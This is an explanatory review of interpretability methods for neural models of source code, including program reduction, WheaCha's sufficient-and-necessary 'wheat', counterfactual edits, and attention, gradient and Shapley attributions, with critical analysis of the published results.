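The lists for `main` are easy to interpret, because a Java program starts in a method that returns nothing and takes an array of strings, usually called `args`. With Perses, code2seq's reduced `main` methods contained only four different tokens in total, and three of them were key features. Nearly all of these methods must have shrunk to something like `void f(String args) { }`, so code2seq can apparently predict `main` from little more than the signature.

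For `equals`, the types `boolean` and `Object` also match the standard signature. `Stock` is harder to explain, because it looks like the name of a class from one project, yet it occurs in at least half of the programs that delta debugging reduced. The sample probably contained many similar methods from one source, in which case the token reflects the sample rather than the label. The paper doesn't give the number of programs for each label, but a related variable-renaming test used between 280 and 328 programs for all ten labels combined. An even split would be around 30 per label, so a single project could easily dominate a list.

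The `hashCode` lists suggest two explanations, which could both be true of the same model. Delta debugging keeps the token `hashCode`, presumably from calls to the `hashCode` methods of other objects. With Perses, `hashCode` falls below the 50% line and `prime` appears instead. Some Java editors use the variable names `prime` and `result` when they generate a `hashCode` method automatically, so here the model seems to recognise boilerplate.

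The rule is much less informative for `init`, where code2seq's only key feature is `void`. A Java method needs a return type, so neither search could have deleted this token, and its presence is no evidence that the model used it. With Perses, `void` is a key feature for six of the ten labels in code2seq, so it cannot explain why the model predicts `init` rather than `setUp`. The rule would be more informative if it compared a token's frequency in the reduced programs for one label with its frequency in those for the other labels, which would exclude `void` but keep `args`.

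Code2seq has no key features for `get`, because Perses left 16 different tokens in the reduced programs and none appeared in as many as half of them. Rabin and colleagues suggest that such lists may give an intuition about whether a model is learning a label correctly, but all the pooled predictions were correct. Methods called `get` return all sorts of things, so they may have no word in common. Code2seq also encodes the paths between tokens, and a common tree shape would not show up in a list of words. The procedure collects node types as well as tokens, but the published lists contain only tokens.

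Another problem is that programmers use different names for the same thing. In `equals`, `o` and `obj` are both common names for the parameter. Both can reach 50% only if the programs split exactly evenly between them or some programs contain both. If programmers had split evenly among three names, with one in each program, none would have reached 50%, even though all three have the same function.

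Across the ten labels, the programs reduced by delta debugging contained 324 candidate tokens, and those reduced by Perses contained 238. Rabin and colleagues conclude that Perses reveals more label-specific features and delta debugging more sparse ones. However, Perses found slightly fewer key features (47 against 52), though they made up a larger share of its candidates (20% against 16%). Perses mostly removes candidates that are not key features, which is useful but a smaller gain than the wording suggests. For `toString`, it even left slightly more candidates than delta debugging.

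### Three explanations of one prediction

Rabin also reduced the `main` method from the start of this section by deleting single characters. With the two earlier results, this makes three reduced programs for which code2seq still predicts the name `main`.

| Unit of deletion | Reduced program |
|---|---|
| Character | `d f(Sg[]r) {y(C,""); Main(ar); }` |
| Token | `void f(String[]args) { (""); (args); }` |
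| Tree node | `void f(String args) { }` |

The character version has lost `void`, `String` and `args`, but it still calls something named `Main`. code2seq predicts names word by word, so the body now contains the name it has to predict.

Rabin and colleagues present such differences as a benefit, but the example undermines their claim that a reduced program contains the features the model "must need" for its prediction. Code2seq predicts `main` without `String args` when `Main` is present, and without `Main` when the signature is intact. Either clue is enough on its own, so neither is necessary, as with the imaginary model A in the swap example.

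The choice of search method also affects the pooled lists, which may be why `hashCode` and `prime` swap positions. Comparing the results of both back ends is an easy precaution. If they disagree, either more than one set of tokens is sufficient for the prediction, or one of the searches kept tokens that only the grammar required. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both methods could miss the same alternative set.

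Even the shortest of the three results does not show whether the model is responding to the word `args`, to the type `String`, or to the fact that the method has one parameter. Perses can delete the parameter `String args` only as a whole, because Java does not allow a parameter with a type but no name. To separate these possibilities, one would have to substitute a different name or type and see whether the prediction changes.

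## Removing or replacing features to see whether the prediction changes

Suppose a vulnerability detector's output depends on only two tokens in C functions: `gets`, which reads input of any length, and `strcpy`, which copies a string without checking its size. The detector flags a function that contains both. Either token alone may be enough to trigger the flag, or the detector may need both. The tokens a tool selects depend on which of these is true and on the tool's rule for selecting features.

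| Rule | Either token is enough | The detector needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set that keeps the prediction | one token | both tokens |
| Smallest set whose removal changes the prediction | both tokens | one token |
| Smallest set that does both | both tokens | both tokens |

Suppose a detector flags a function that contains both `gets` and `strcpy`. If either token is enough for the detector to flag it, program reduction might return only `gets`, and the user won't learn that `strcpy` matters too. Deleting `gets` from the full function wouldn't change the label, because `strcpy` is still there. If the detector needs both tokens, a removal test omits `strcpy`, because deleting `gets` already changes the label and the test stops there.

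The combined rule lists both tokens whether they are alternatives or only work together. Running reduction and a removal test on the same function would distinguish the two cases. If reduction keeps one token and the prediction changes only when both are removed, the tokens are alternatives. If reduction keeps both and removing either one changes the prediction, the prediction depends on having both.

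### Wheat and chaff

*WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) uses the combined rule. It calls the selected features "wheat" and the rest of the program "chaff". The wheat for a model M and a program P is a set of statements W that meets four requirements.

1. Constituent: all of W's tokens come from P, in the same order.
2. Sufficient: M(W) = M(P).
3. Necessary: M(P \ W) ≠ M(P), where P \ W is the program without W.
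4. Minimum: no smaller set meets the other requirements.

The last requirement is much stricter than 1-minimality, because it excludes every smaller set.

Wang and colleagues prove that every prediction has wheat by starting from the whole method body, which they take to be both sufficient and necessary, and arguing that a smallest sufficient and necessary set must exist. The proof assumes that the model changes its prediction when the body is empty. Delta debugging relies on a similar assumption, which Cleve and Zeller state as the axiom that the empty input must not cause the failure. Assuming that the prediction changes is reasonable for a label such as `addItem`. But a bug detector probably predicts "no bug" for an empty function too, in which case no part of a function can be necessary for that prediction.

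Their running example is a Java method whose correct name is `addItem`. It gets a list called `mItems` from `retQueue()` and returns early if its `position` argument is greater than `mItems.size()`. Otherwise it inserts a new item with `mItems.add(position, genItem());`, calls `notifyItemInserted(position);` and ends with `log("Add item;");`.

In this example, seq-GNN, a graph network for method naming, predicts `addItem` with a probability of 0.743, and the second most likely name is `retQueue` at 0.101. The wheat, or key input feature, is the call `mItems.add();`. seq-GNN still predicts `addItem` when given only this call, but predicts `retQueue` when the call is removed.

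The line `log("Add item;");` is also sufficient for the prediction `addItem`, but removing it from the method barely changes the probabilities of the top five names. Since SIVAND tests only for sufficiency, it could return this line as the explanation. Wang and colleagues consider this a fundamental flaw and report that deleting the features SIVAND finds almost never changes a prediction. They give no percentage, but the claim fits the earlier `main` example, where removing either clue alone did not change code2seq's prediction.

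The criticism applies less to SIVAND's output than to Rabin and colleagues' claim that their models rely on a few features. But Wang and colleagues also overreach when they say that seq-GNN does not even need the `log` line, "let alone use it", because a model can use a feature it does not need. The detector in the two-token example does not need `gets` but still reacts to it.

### Why delta debugging stalls

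In the `addItem` example, removing `mItems.add()` changes the prediction even though the method still contains the `log` line, which is sufficient by itself for the original prediction. The other remaining statements must make seq-GNN predict a different name. A model is monotonic if a program always keeps the prediction when it contains a sufficient fragment, so seq-GNN is not monotonic.

In a monotonic model, the wheat would need at least one token from every sufficient fragment, because otherwise the remaining program would still contain a complete fragment and keep the prediction. The wheat would therefore include part of every alternative clue, as it does in the two-token example. In seq-GNN's case, however, the wheat is a single call and a second clue stays in the chaff, so a short wheat doesn't prove that the model had only one clue.

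Delta debugging also depends on monotonicity. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists it as one of three assumptions under which a search could always find the smallest failing program. In practice, the assumptions often fail, so the search returns a 1-minimal result instead.

Wang and colleagues ran delta debugging on the `addItem` method with a test that checked both sufficiency and necessity. The method's body has 19 tokens, not counting punctuation. Two successful halvings left five tokens, and the search could not reduce them further. The dots below mark deleted tokens.

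```
size  return  mItems  add  position    kept
 .    return  mItems  add  position    lost
size    .     mItems  add  position    lost
size  return  mItems  add     .        lost
 .      .     mItems  add     .        kept
```

Three of the five tokens are unnecessary, but deleting any one of them makes seq-GNN predict another name. The prediction stays the same only when all three are deleted together. Delta debugging never tries that combination and returns `size(); return; mItems.add(position);`.

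Wang and colleagues write that delta debugging loses its guarantee of 1-minimality on such models, but their own trace contradicts this. The search tried and failed to remove each of the five tokens, so the result is 1-minimal, though it is more than twice as long as the best one.

### How HuoYan finds the wheat

Even this short method's 19 tokens have 524,288 subsets, so testing every subset is impractical for most programs. Wang and colleagues' tool, HuoYan, instead finds a few statements that contain the wheat (the Reduce stage) and then trims them (the Mutate stage).

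Reduce works on whole statements.

1. Split the method into a list of statements.
2. Take each statement alone. Run the model on it, and run the model again on the method without it.
3. If one or more statements are both sufficient and necessary, keep them all and stop.
4. Otherwise, try every pair of statements, then every group of three, and so on.

In the example, Reduce rejects the `log` line because it isn't necessary, and keeps `mItems.add(position, genItem());`. The number of groups grows quickly. A method with 20 statements has 1,350 groups of up to three statements, and each requires up to two runs of the model. The search is practical only because it usually ends early. In over a million programs, HuoYan never needed more than three statements.

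Mutate then goes through the syntax tree of the remaining code, starting at the leaves.

1. Delete a leaf and check both requirements again.
2. If the deletion fails, replace the leaf with an out-of-vocabulary name, which is a word the model never saw in training.
3. If that fails too, restore the original.
4. Repeat until a full pass changes nothing.

Here HuoYan can neither delete nor replace `mItems` or `add`, but it can delete both arguments, so `mItems.add()` remains.

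The replacement step tests substitutions, which SIVAND and Perses do not. Suppose the code has been reduced to `foo.bar`, and reducing it further to `foo` changes the prediction. If replacing `bar` with an unknown word, `oov`, preserves the prediction, then the prediction depends on a field access on `foo` but not on which field. With deletion alone, `bar` would have looked like a key feature.

Non-monotonicity can cause errors in HuoYan too, but Wang and colleagues expect fewer of them because the unnecessary code that Reduce leaves in a fragment comes from the same statement as the wheat. Delta debugging leaves in arbitrary pieces of the program.

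The necessity test has its own artefacts. If HuoYan removes `mItems.add()` from the tree, the arguments `position` and `genItem()` lose their parent node. HuoYan attaches them to the method body as separate statements, so the model receives a program containing the line `position;`, which no programmer would write. To check whether this affects the wheat, Wang and colleagues retrained the models on similar fragments and nearly always found the same wheat.

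### What the wheat consists of

The evaluation covers four models. code2vec and seq-GNN predict the names of Java methods. GGNN, the graph network that Allamanis and colleagues introduced for variable misuse, runs on C# code. CodeBERT writes short descriptions of Java functions. The ranges in the table cover three Java datasets of different sizes.

| Model | Mean time | Mean wheat size (tokens) | Delta debugging (tokens) | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic |
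|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 14–20 s | 8.5–9.9 | 14.2–17.1 | 50–59% | 41–50% | – |
| seq-GNN | 10–12 s | 5.7–6.8 | 10.0–14.8 | 64–78% | 22–33% | 0.7–2.7% |
| GGNN | 7.5 s | 6.8 | 14.2 | 53% | 46% | 0.5% |
| CodeBERT | 11 s | 6.8 | 13.6 | 49% | 51% | – |

Delta debugging took about as long as HuoYan and was faster in three of the eight combinations of model and dataset. But it found the same wheat for fewer than 9% of the programs and a larger set for all the others. Wang and colleagues state that no wheat exceeded 15 tokens, although their statistics for a later experiment include some with 16 and 17.

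In that experiment, a brute-force search for even smaller sets tested the possible subsets for 79,208 methods. It took almost three months and never found a smaller set than HuoYan's. This is strong evidence that HuoYan's search works, at least for short methods. The check was limited to methods with few tokens or small wheat, and covered code2vec, seq-GNN and two other naming models but not GGNN or CodeBERT.

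Wang and colleagues call wheat lexical if each of its statements has been reduced to a single identifier. For example, the wheat for a method that sorts an array by swapping neighbours is the variable name `swapped`. Wheat is syntactic if at least one statement still contains an expression, such as `while (!done)` in a method called `checkDone`. They conclude that all four models depend mainly on lexical features. Their figures support this for seq-GNN, but code2vec's wheat is split almost evenly between the two types on two of its three datasets, and CodeBERT's is slightly more often syntactic.

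The semantic category applies only to seq-GNN and GGNN, whose input graphs contain extra edges for relations such as where a variable last received its value. Wheat is semantic if it no longer meets the requirements when these edges are removed. This is true of fewer than 3% of programs, so the extra edges rarely appear in the explanations. The models may still use them, because the minimum requirement always selects the shorter set, and a data-flow relation needs code at both ends while an informative name needs only one token. The edges could also raise a model's confidence without being necessary for any label.

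Wang and colleagues also used wheat to search a model's training data. For a new method, they ranked training methods with the same label by how similar their wheat was, reasoning that the model had learned the pattern from the closest matches. In a study, 32 data scientists rated this search against a baseline that compared whole methods, using a five-point scale. They gave it 4.7 for finding structurally similar examples (the baseline got 2.1), but only 3.1 for whether they would feel comfortable using the model. In interviews, those who gave low scores said that even an accurate explanation does not help much if the model uses "almost random textual properties". The researchers had told participants that the model had learned from the retrieved programs, so the ratings are not evidence that it had.

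The final version appeared at SPLASH 2023, a conference on programming languages. According to its abstract, neither SIVAND nor counterfactual explanations capture wheat precisely. This is expected because neither looks for sets that are both sufficient and necessary. Another experiment was more informative because it did not depend on WheaCha's own definition of a key feature. It gave people models with deliberate defects, such as training on wrong labels. Users identified the faulty models far more accurately with WheaCha than with SIVAND, counterfactual explanations or two general attribution methods.

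### Tokens that shift the model's confidence

A model can become much less certain of a label while still predicting it. In their 2023 study of distractors, Rabin and colleagues recorded the model's probability score during delta debugging to measure these smaller effects. Whenever deleting tokens left the label unchanged, they compared the score with that of the previous step. If it had risen or fallen by at least 0.1, they counted the deleted tokens as distractors.

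In one example, code2seq correctly names a Java method `addMember`. At one step, deleting the keywords `throw` and `new` lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.75. In an `equals` method, deleting the variable name `otherCast` and the dot after it raised the score from 0.32 to 0.44.

The researchers first describe a "distractor" as a feature that casts doubt on the prediction, which fits only `otherCast` and its dot. `throw` and `new` supported the prediction, so they would normally count as useful features. The study's definition includes both kinds, but its results list them separately. The researchers tested seven models on four tasks, with 1,000 random programs each.

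| Task | Model | Programs with a rise | Programs with a fall | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection (C) | RNN | 42% | 44% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Vulnerability detection (C) | CNN | 32% | 54% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Method naming (Java) | code2vec | 46% | 64% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Method naming (Java) | code2seq | 45% | 73% | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Variable misuse (Python) | RNN | 85% | 94% | 0.45 | 0.64 |
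| Variable misuse (Python) | transformer | 80% | 95% | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Code search (Java) | CodeBERT | 29% | 34% | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Confidence falls more often than it rises for every model, which makes sense because the search removes most of the program. More surprisingly, for at least 28% of the programs in each task, some deletion made the model noticeably more confident.

Rabin and colleagues suggest that code2vec is the most susceptible to distractors because its score moves the furthest, but the comparison is unfair because its score has more room to move. Vulnerability detection and code search have only two labels, so as long as the predicted label stays the same, its probability must remain at or above 0.5 and can't move by more than 0.5. The three models for these tasks come close to that limit. code2vec chooses among a huge number of names, so its top choice can win with a low probability.

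They also suggest that CodeBERT relies more heavily on individual tokens than the other models do. This doesn't seem to follow, because CodeBERT had the smallest share of programs with a noticeable fall and the smallest changes overall, which would ordinarily mean that single deletions affect it less.

The most frequent distractors are `if`, `return`, `0`, `=`, the dot and the semicolon, which are also among the most common symbols in the languages. The study does not adjust for frequency, so these tokens may rank highly simply because they occur often. It is also difficult to isolate the effect of one token, because the search often deletes several at once, and always from a program that has already lost other tokens. The same keyword might have a different effect if it were deleted first.

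### Edits that flip the prediction

A programmer who receives a warning usually wants to know what to change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, by Cito and colleagues, studies this question for three models at Facebook that review code changes before a human does. The models, all transformers similar to BERT, predict whether a change will slow the software down, whether its test plan should include a screenshot, and whether it lets untrusted data spread.

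In the main example, a programmer replaces a call to `genStoreHandle` with a call to the less efficient `genHandle` and adds several other lines. The model predicts a slowdown. The explanation states that the model would not have predicted a slowdown if the new call had been to `genSimple`. This directs the programmer to the call and suggests that the other lines can be checked later.

Cito and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as an edit to a program that changes both the model's prediction and the correct answer, while the program still looks natural, meaning that it could have come from the training data. An adversarial example changes the prediction but not the correct answer.

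Software cannot check whether an edit has changed the correct answer. If the model is accurate on natural code, a flipped prediction usually means that the answer has changed. But if the prediction flips after an edit that is obviously irrelevant to the question, the model is wrong about either the original program or the edited one, and the programmer has a reason to distrust the warning. For example, if a model predicts a slowdown and the only edit found to flip that prediction is to an unrelated line of interface code, the warning is probably a false alarm.

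Replacing a return value with `await 5` might change the prediction, but only because no real program contains such code. To keep the edits natural, the tool uses a masked language model, a network that fills in blanks. It hides one or more tokens, generates plausible replacements with the network, and runs the reviewing model on each result. It starts with single tokens. If no replacement changes the prediction, it extends the most promising candidate by another token and tries again.

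Before building the tool, the researchers discussed about ten predictions with each of three engineers. The engineers found it confusing when an edit renamed a class in one place but not in others, so the tool changes every occurrence of an identifier. They also disliked explanations whose edits were far apart, so it prioritizes edits that are close together.

Three engineers and research scientists then judged explanations for 30 code changes. They found 25 useful, nine of them very useful. They also correctly judged whether the model's prediction was right in 26 cases. When an explanation pointed to irrelevant code or made no sense, they took this as a sign of a false alarm. But nobody judged the same changes without explanations, so it's unclear how much the explanations helped. One participant warned of confirmation bias, because an explanation that matches what a person already suspects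 is easy to believe.

In another experiment, Cito and colleagues compared the tool with SEDC, an algorithm that deletes tokens until the prediction flips. They used both to explain predictions about untrusted data, and human experts had already written down their reasons for each case. In 10 of 11 cases, one of the tool's five best explanations matched the experts' reasons. An explanation won if it matched and was shorter than its competitor. The tool won or tied in 10 cases, and SEDC won or tied in two.

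The selection of cases favours the tool. The researchers drew 30 code changes and dropped those for which the tool found no counterfactual with at most five edited tokens, which left 11. The tool therefore seems to have found no short explanation for most of the sample. The cases were not filtered this way for SEDC, which found nothing in four of the 11. Two of the researchers also decided which explanations matched, using a 50% overlap in tokens as the threshold. The result is promising, but the sample is too small and its selection too one-sided to show that replacing tokens works better than deleting them.

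The tool takes between 30 seconds for a small change and 10 minutes for a very large one. That is acceptable at Facebook because the explanations can be ready before the review begins.

### Deletion and replacement

In principle, replacement produces more realistic programs than deletion does. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested this on English news texts by counting how often a language model found an altered text less probable than 99% of the originals. For an instruction-tuned model, erasing tokens made between 12% and 60% of the texts this improbable, depending on how the tokens were chosen. Replacing tokens with an "unknown" symbol did so for at least 98% of the texts, and edits by another language model did so for around 5%. However, for a fine-tuned version of the same model, no method exceeded about 5%, so the risk of producing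 improbable texts depends on the model's training. If code models behave similarly, HuoYan's out-of-vocabulary names are riskier than edits by a masked language model, and checks such as retraining become more important.

Replacement can also make it unclear which token changed the prediction. If replacing `genHandle` with `genSimple` removes the predicted slowdown, the reason may be that the slow call is gone, or that the model has learned to associate `genSimple` with fast code. If many replacements have the same effect, the original token is more likely to be the cause. The tool can provide this evidence because it often finds many counterfactuals for one code change (up to 124 in the comparison with SEDC).

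*iFlip* (2026), which explains text classifiers, searches for edits that change the prediction by returning each failed edit to the language model that proposed it, with feedback for the next attempt. *VISION* (2025) trains vulnerability detectors on pairs of harmless functions and their vulnerable counterfactuals so that the detectors depend less on spurious features.

For detectors that read code as a graph, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, remove edges instead of editing tokens. Their tool, CFExplainer, looks for the graph G′ that is closest to the original graph G but gets a different label:

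minimise d(G′, G) subject to M(G′) ≠ M(G).

The distance d can be the number of missing edges. Trying every combination of edges would take too long, so CFExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights together. Chu and colleagues call this a black-box method, although adjusting weights this way normally requires gradients from the model.

They illustrate the idea with a real vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video-processing program. The code reads a chunk size from a web server without checking whether it is negative, uses it to calculate a buffer size, and writes past the end of the buffer. A tool that looks for a sufficient part of the graph highlights the lines that write to the buffer. The counterfactual removes one edge, the flow of data from the chunk size to the buffer size. This leads the programmer to where the bad value enters.

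This edge causes the detector's warning. Chu and colleagues call it the root cause of the vulnerability, which is accurate only if the detector has learned what makes the code unsafe. The smallest change to the graph also may not correspond to a repair. For example, a programmer could fix the bug by rejecting negative chunk sizes, which would leave the edge from the chunk size to the buffer size in place.

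## Scoring every token with attention, gradients and Shapley values

Reduction and removal tests divide a program into key features and everything else. An attribution method scores every token's influence on the prediction, so it can also rank tokens by importance. Wang and colleagues object that a ranking does not show where the key features end. A user can take the top ten tokens or the top 10%, but the scores don't justify either cut-off.

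Studies of code models mostly score tokens using attention weights, leave-one-out deletion, Integrated Gradients or Shapley values. These methods differ in how much compute and model access they need, and their scores can differ even for a detector that depends on only two tokens.

### How the four scores work

An attention-based model computes attention weights with every prediction, so reading them takes almost no extra computation, but it requires white-box access. Code2vec assigns these weights to paths in the syntax tree, while a transformer assigns them to pairs of tokens.

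Leave-one-out deletion only needs the model's output. If f(x) is the model's score for the predicted label on program x, such as a probability, then token i gets

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i).

A method of 76 tokens takes 77 runs of the model.

Gradient methods replace the deletion with a tiny change in the numbers that represent a token. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all tokens at once. But the gradient can be close to zero for a token that matters a great deal, because the output has already levelled off. This is the saturation problem. Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, deals with it by starting from a baseline x′, an input that is supposed to carry no information, and adding up the gradients on the way from there to the real input:

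IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Software approximates the integral in steps, then adds the results for all the numbers that represent a token to get that token's score. The scores of all tokens add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. SHAP (2017) applies them to models, with the tokens as players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the tokens in the set S are present, and let d be the number of tokens. Then

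φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The last bracket is what token i adds to S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in S come before i if all tokens arrive in random order. A token's Shapley value is therefore its average contribution over all orders of arrival.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list four conditions that only the Shapley formula meets. The scores add up to the total change in output, interchangeable tokens get equal scores, a token that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's scores. The proof takes v as given, so a researcher still has to decide how to represent absent tokens. The value v(S) could be the output after deleting the tokens outside S,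 after replacing them with a placeholder, or averaged over many replacements. These choices can lead to different Shapley values for the same prediction.

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of tokens. For 76 tokens that is about 7.6 × 10²² runs, and Sarpong and Commey consider more than about 20 features generally infeasible. In practice, tools estimate the values by sampling. They can add the tokens in random orders, which takes about one run per token for each order, and halving the error requires four times as many orders. KernelSHAP, a black-box method, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear formula with one coefficient per token. If it used every subset with the right weights, the coefficients would equal the Shapley values.

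### Scores for two tokens

The earlier vulnerability detector, which depends only on `gets` and `strcpy`, outputs 1 if it flags a function and 0 otherwise. For a function that contains both tokens, the scores are as follows.

| Score (`gets`, `strcpy`) | Either token is enough | The detector needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline without either token | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

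If either token is enough on its own, leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, the same as a bracket that has no effect on the detector's output. If both are required, each scores 1, so the scores add up to 2 even though the output can only change by 1.

A token's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the output over the two orders in which the tokens can be added. If either token is enough, the first one added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing. If the detector requires both, the first changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each token is first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is ½ in both cases.

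Shapley values therefore capture alternative clues, but they don't show whether two tokens are alternatives or work only in combination. Adding leave-one-out scores would distinguish the two cases here. If a token's Shapley value is ½, a leave-one-out score of 0 means that it has a substitute, and a score of 1 means that the detector doesn't work without it.

Integrated Gradients also needs outputs for tokens that are partly present. If x₁ and x₂ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), the simplest formula for a detector that needs both tokens is x₁x₂, the example Sarpong and Commey work through. On the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for x₁ equals x₂, which rises steadily from 0 to 1, so its average is ½. The formula for a detector that needs only one token, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, gives the same average.

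But a network could also compute x₁²x₂. Its output would match x₁x₂ for all four combinations of tokens, yet Integrated Gradients would assign ⅔ to `gets` and ⅓ to `strcpy`. This is a particular problem for code, because a program either contains `gets` or doesn't, so the scores depend partly on how the network behaves on inputs it can never receive in use.

Attribution methods also disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, none specific to code, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

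### Attention as an explanation

Code2vec's attention weights look like an explanation because they are positive and add up to 1. The model's own formula shows what they leave out. If v_y is the stored vector for the name y, the score of that name is the code vector multiplied by v_y, or

(Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ) · v_y = Σᵢ αᵢ (cᵢ · v_y).

Path i therefore contributes αᵢ (cᵢ · v_y), where the attention weight αᵢ is only the first factor. A path with a large weight can add little to the predicted name's score or even lower it. The weights are also the same for every name, so they can't explain why code2vec chose "swap" over "sort". Multiplying each weight by the second factor would give a score specific to each name with almost no extra computation. Code2seq has less of this problem because it computes new weights for each part of the name.

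Choosing which attention weights to read is harder in transformers. The variable-misuse transformer in the SIVAND study has six layers with eight heads each, and every head (a separate attention calculation) produces its own weights. After the first layer, each token's vector also contains information from other tokens, so attention to the position of `temp` may not be attention to `temp` itself.

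*Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) tests whether attention explains the output of a German–English translation model by replacing the model's attention with counterfactual mechanisms. The model still produced 68% of its original function words but only 21% of its original content words. Attention therefore mattered for most content words, but the original weights are a poor explanation for the function words that stayed the same.

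Several studies of pre-trained code models describe attention in general instead of explaining single predictions. *Diet Code Is Healthy* averages CodeBERT's attention weights over functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code, to find which tokens and kinds of statement receive the most attention. It uses the pre-trained model before it has learned any particular task, so the results can't show what a later bug prediction depends on. *What Do They Capture?* (2022) looks for high attention between tokens that share a parent in the syntax tree, such as `for` and `in`. This can show that a model represents grammar, but not that it uses grammar to make a given prediction.

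*Explainable AI for Pre-Trained Code Models* (2022) is closer to actual tasks because it adds up attention by token category while the models translate code into another language or refine it. In translation, names of methods and variables received 42% of the normalized attention, while calls, types and keywords received 51%. In refinement, the shares were 56% and 38%. The difference is plausible, since a translator has to rebuild the structure in another language, but the study doesn't show what would happen if those tokens changed.

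### AutoFocus

Bui and colleagues tested AutoFocus, which compares attention with statement deletion, on a model that recognises which of ten sorting algorithms a Java program implements. They collected 1,023 programs from GitHub and used about 70% of them for training. A graph network reached 85% accuracy on 200 test programs.

AutoFocus replaces the network's usual last step, which keeps only the largest values, with an attention layer like code2vec's. This layer gives every node of the syntax tree a weight, and AutoFocus adds up the weights of the nodes in each statement. It then deletes statements and records how the model's confidence in the correct algorithm changes. A code editor plug-in shades each statement according to its score.

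For each test program, Bui and colleagues calculated the correlation between the statements' attention scores and the changes in confidence. The mean correlation was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.26. They call this correlation strong and conclude that attention can be used to interpret the network. But the spread suggests that attention was a poor guide for a fair number of programs, and a user who sees only the shading can't tell which ones.

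Statement size could also explain part of the correlation. A statement with more nodes can collect more attention, and deleting it removes more of the program because AutoFocus also deletes all nested statements. In bubble sort, the outer loop contains practically the whole algorithm, so it would probably score highly on both measures even if attention were spread evenly over the nodes. Comparing statements of similar size would show how much of the correlation remains.

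The paper also defines the change as the new confidence minus the old one, and says that a higher value may indicate a more important statement. But deleting an important statement should lower the confidence, making the value negative. The researchers presumably reversed or ignored the sign when they calculated the correlation. Otherwise, 0.65 would mean that attention tends to be higher on statements whose deletion raises the model's confidence.

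### How far attention agrees with SIVAND

Rabin and colleagues made a similar comparison for three of their four models (the RNN has no attention). If SIVAND's reduced program contained k different tokens, they took the k tokens with the highest attention and counted how many were also in the reduced program. For code2vec and code2seq, which assign attention to paths rather than tokens, they went down the list of paths and collected nodes until they had k.

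Even tokens chosen at random would overlap with the reduced program. If the reduced program keeps k of a method's n tokens, k tokens picked at random will include, on average, a fraction k/n of the kept tokens.

| Model | Mean overlap | Range | Rough chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 63.97% | 21–93% | 38% |
| code2seq | 72.57% | 37–95% | 39% |
| transformer | 85.85% | 42–100% | 20–50% |

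The chance levels, which follow from the amount of code SIVAND left over, are approximate because the study measured reduction against removable tokens and the overlap counts distinct tokens, not every occurrence. For code2vec, attention closes about two fifths of the gap between chance and perfect agreement, so the connection is real but much weaker than 64% suggests. Some of the shared tokens may also be in the reduced program only because Java's grammar requires them.

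The transformer's figure is the highest but probably the least informative. SIVAND could not delete any variables in this task, which requires the model to point to variables. If the model's attention concentrates on variables, the overlap will be large whether or not those particular variables mattered to the prediction. For bug-free functions, the two sets were identical in more than 550 cases.

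Rabin and colleagues first say that code2vec's attention correlates poorly with the essential tokens, but later treat the large overlap as a sign that SIVAND retains important features. The later argument assumes that attention identifies important features correctly, whereas Bui and colleagues used deletion to show that it does. Agreement between the two is encouraging, but neither study had predictions whose true key features were known in advance.

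### Attribution scores and wheat

Wang and colleagues tested attention, Integrated Gradients and SHAP against wheat, the smallest set of tokens that is both sufficient and necessary for the model's prediction. They checked whether the highest-scoring tokens included all of a program's wheat. The table gives the percentage of programs for which the top 10%, 50% and 90% of tokens did.

| Model | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Attention |
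|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 8.2 / 13.9 / 27.9 | 4.4 / 6.4 / 55.2 | 52.5 / 62.5 / 69.2 |
| seq-GNN | 1.7 / 10.2 / 25.5 | 6.1 / 12.0 / 60.6 | 41.4 / 51.3 / 60.1 |
| GGNN | 2.0 / 9.2 / 23.2 | 4.7 / 11.7 / 65.2 | 38.2 / 52.5 / 61.2 |
| CodeBERT | 6.2 / 13.1 / 29.5 | 6.2 / 15.7 / 73.6 | 42.0 / 52.0 / 63.1 |

Even the top half of the tokens ranked by Integrated Gradients or SHAP usually misses part of the wheat. Wang and colleagues were surprised that attention does much better until the cut-off includes a very large share of the tokens.

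Requiring complete coverage is a strict test, and the figures for the top 10% are hard to interpret. Among the programs whose wheat the researchers had checked by brute force, the median wheat size was seven tokens for seq-GNN and eight for code2vec. The top 10% of a method's tokens can include that many only if the method has at least 70 or 80 tokens, and most of these methods were short, with a median of five statements. No token ranking could cover wheat of that size in a shorter method, so attention's result of 40 to 50% suggests that the test counted attention scores and wheat in different units. For code2vec, this may be because the model assigns attention to paths, and the top tenth of the paths can touch most of a method's tokens.

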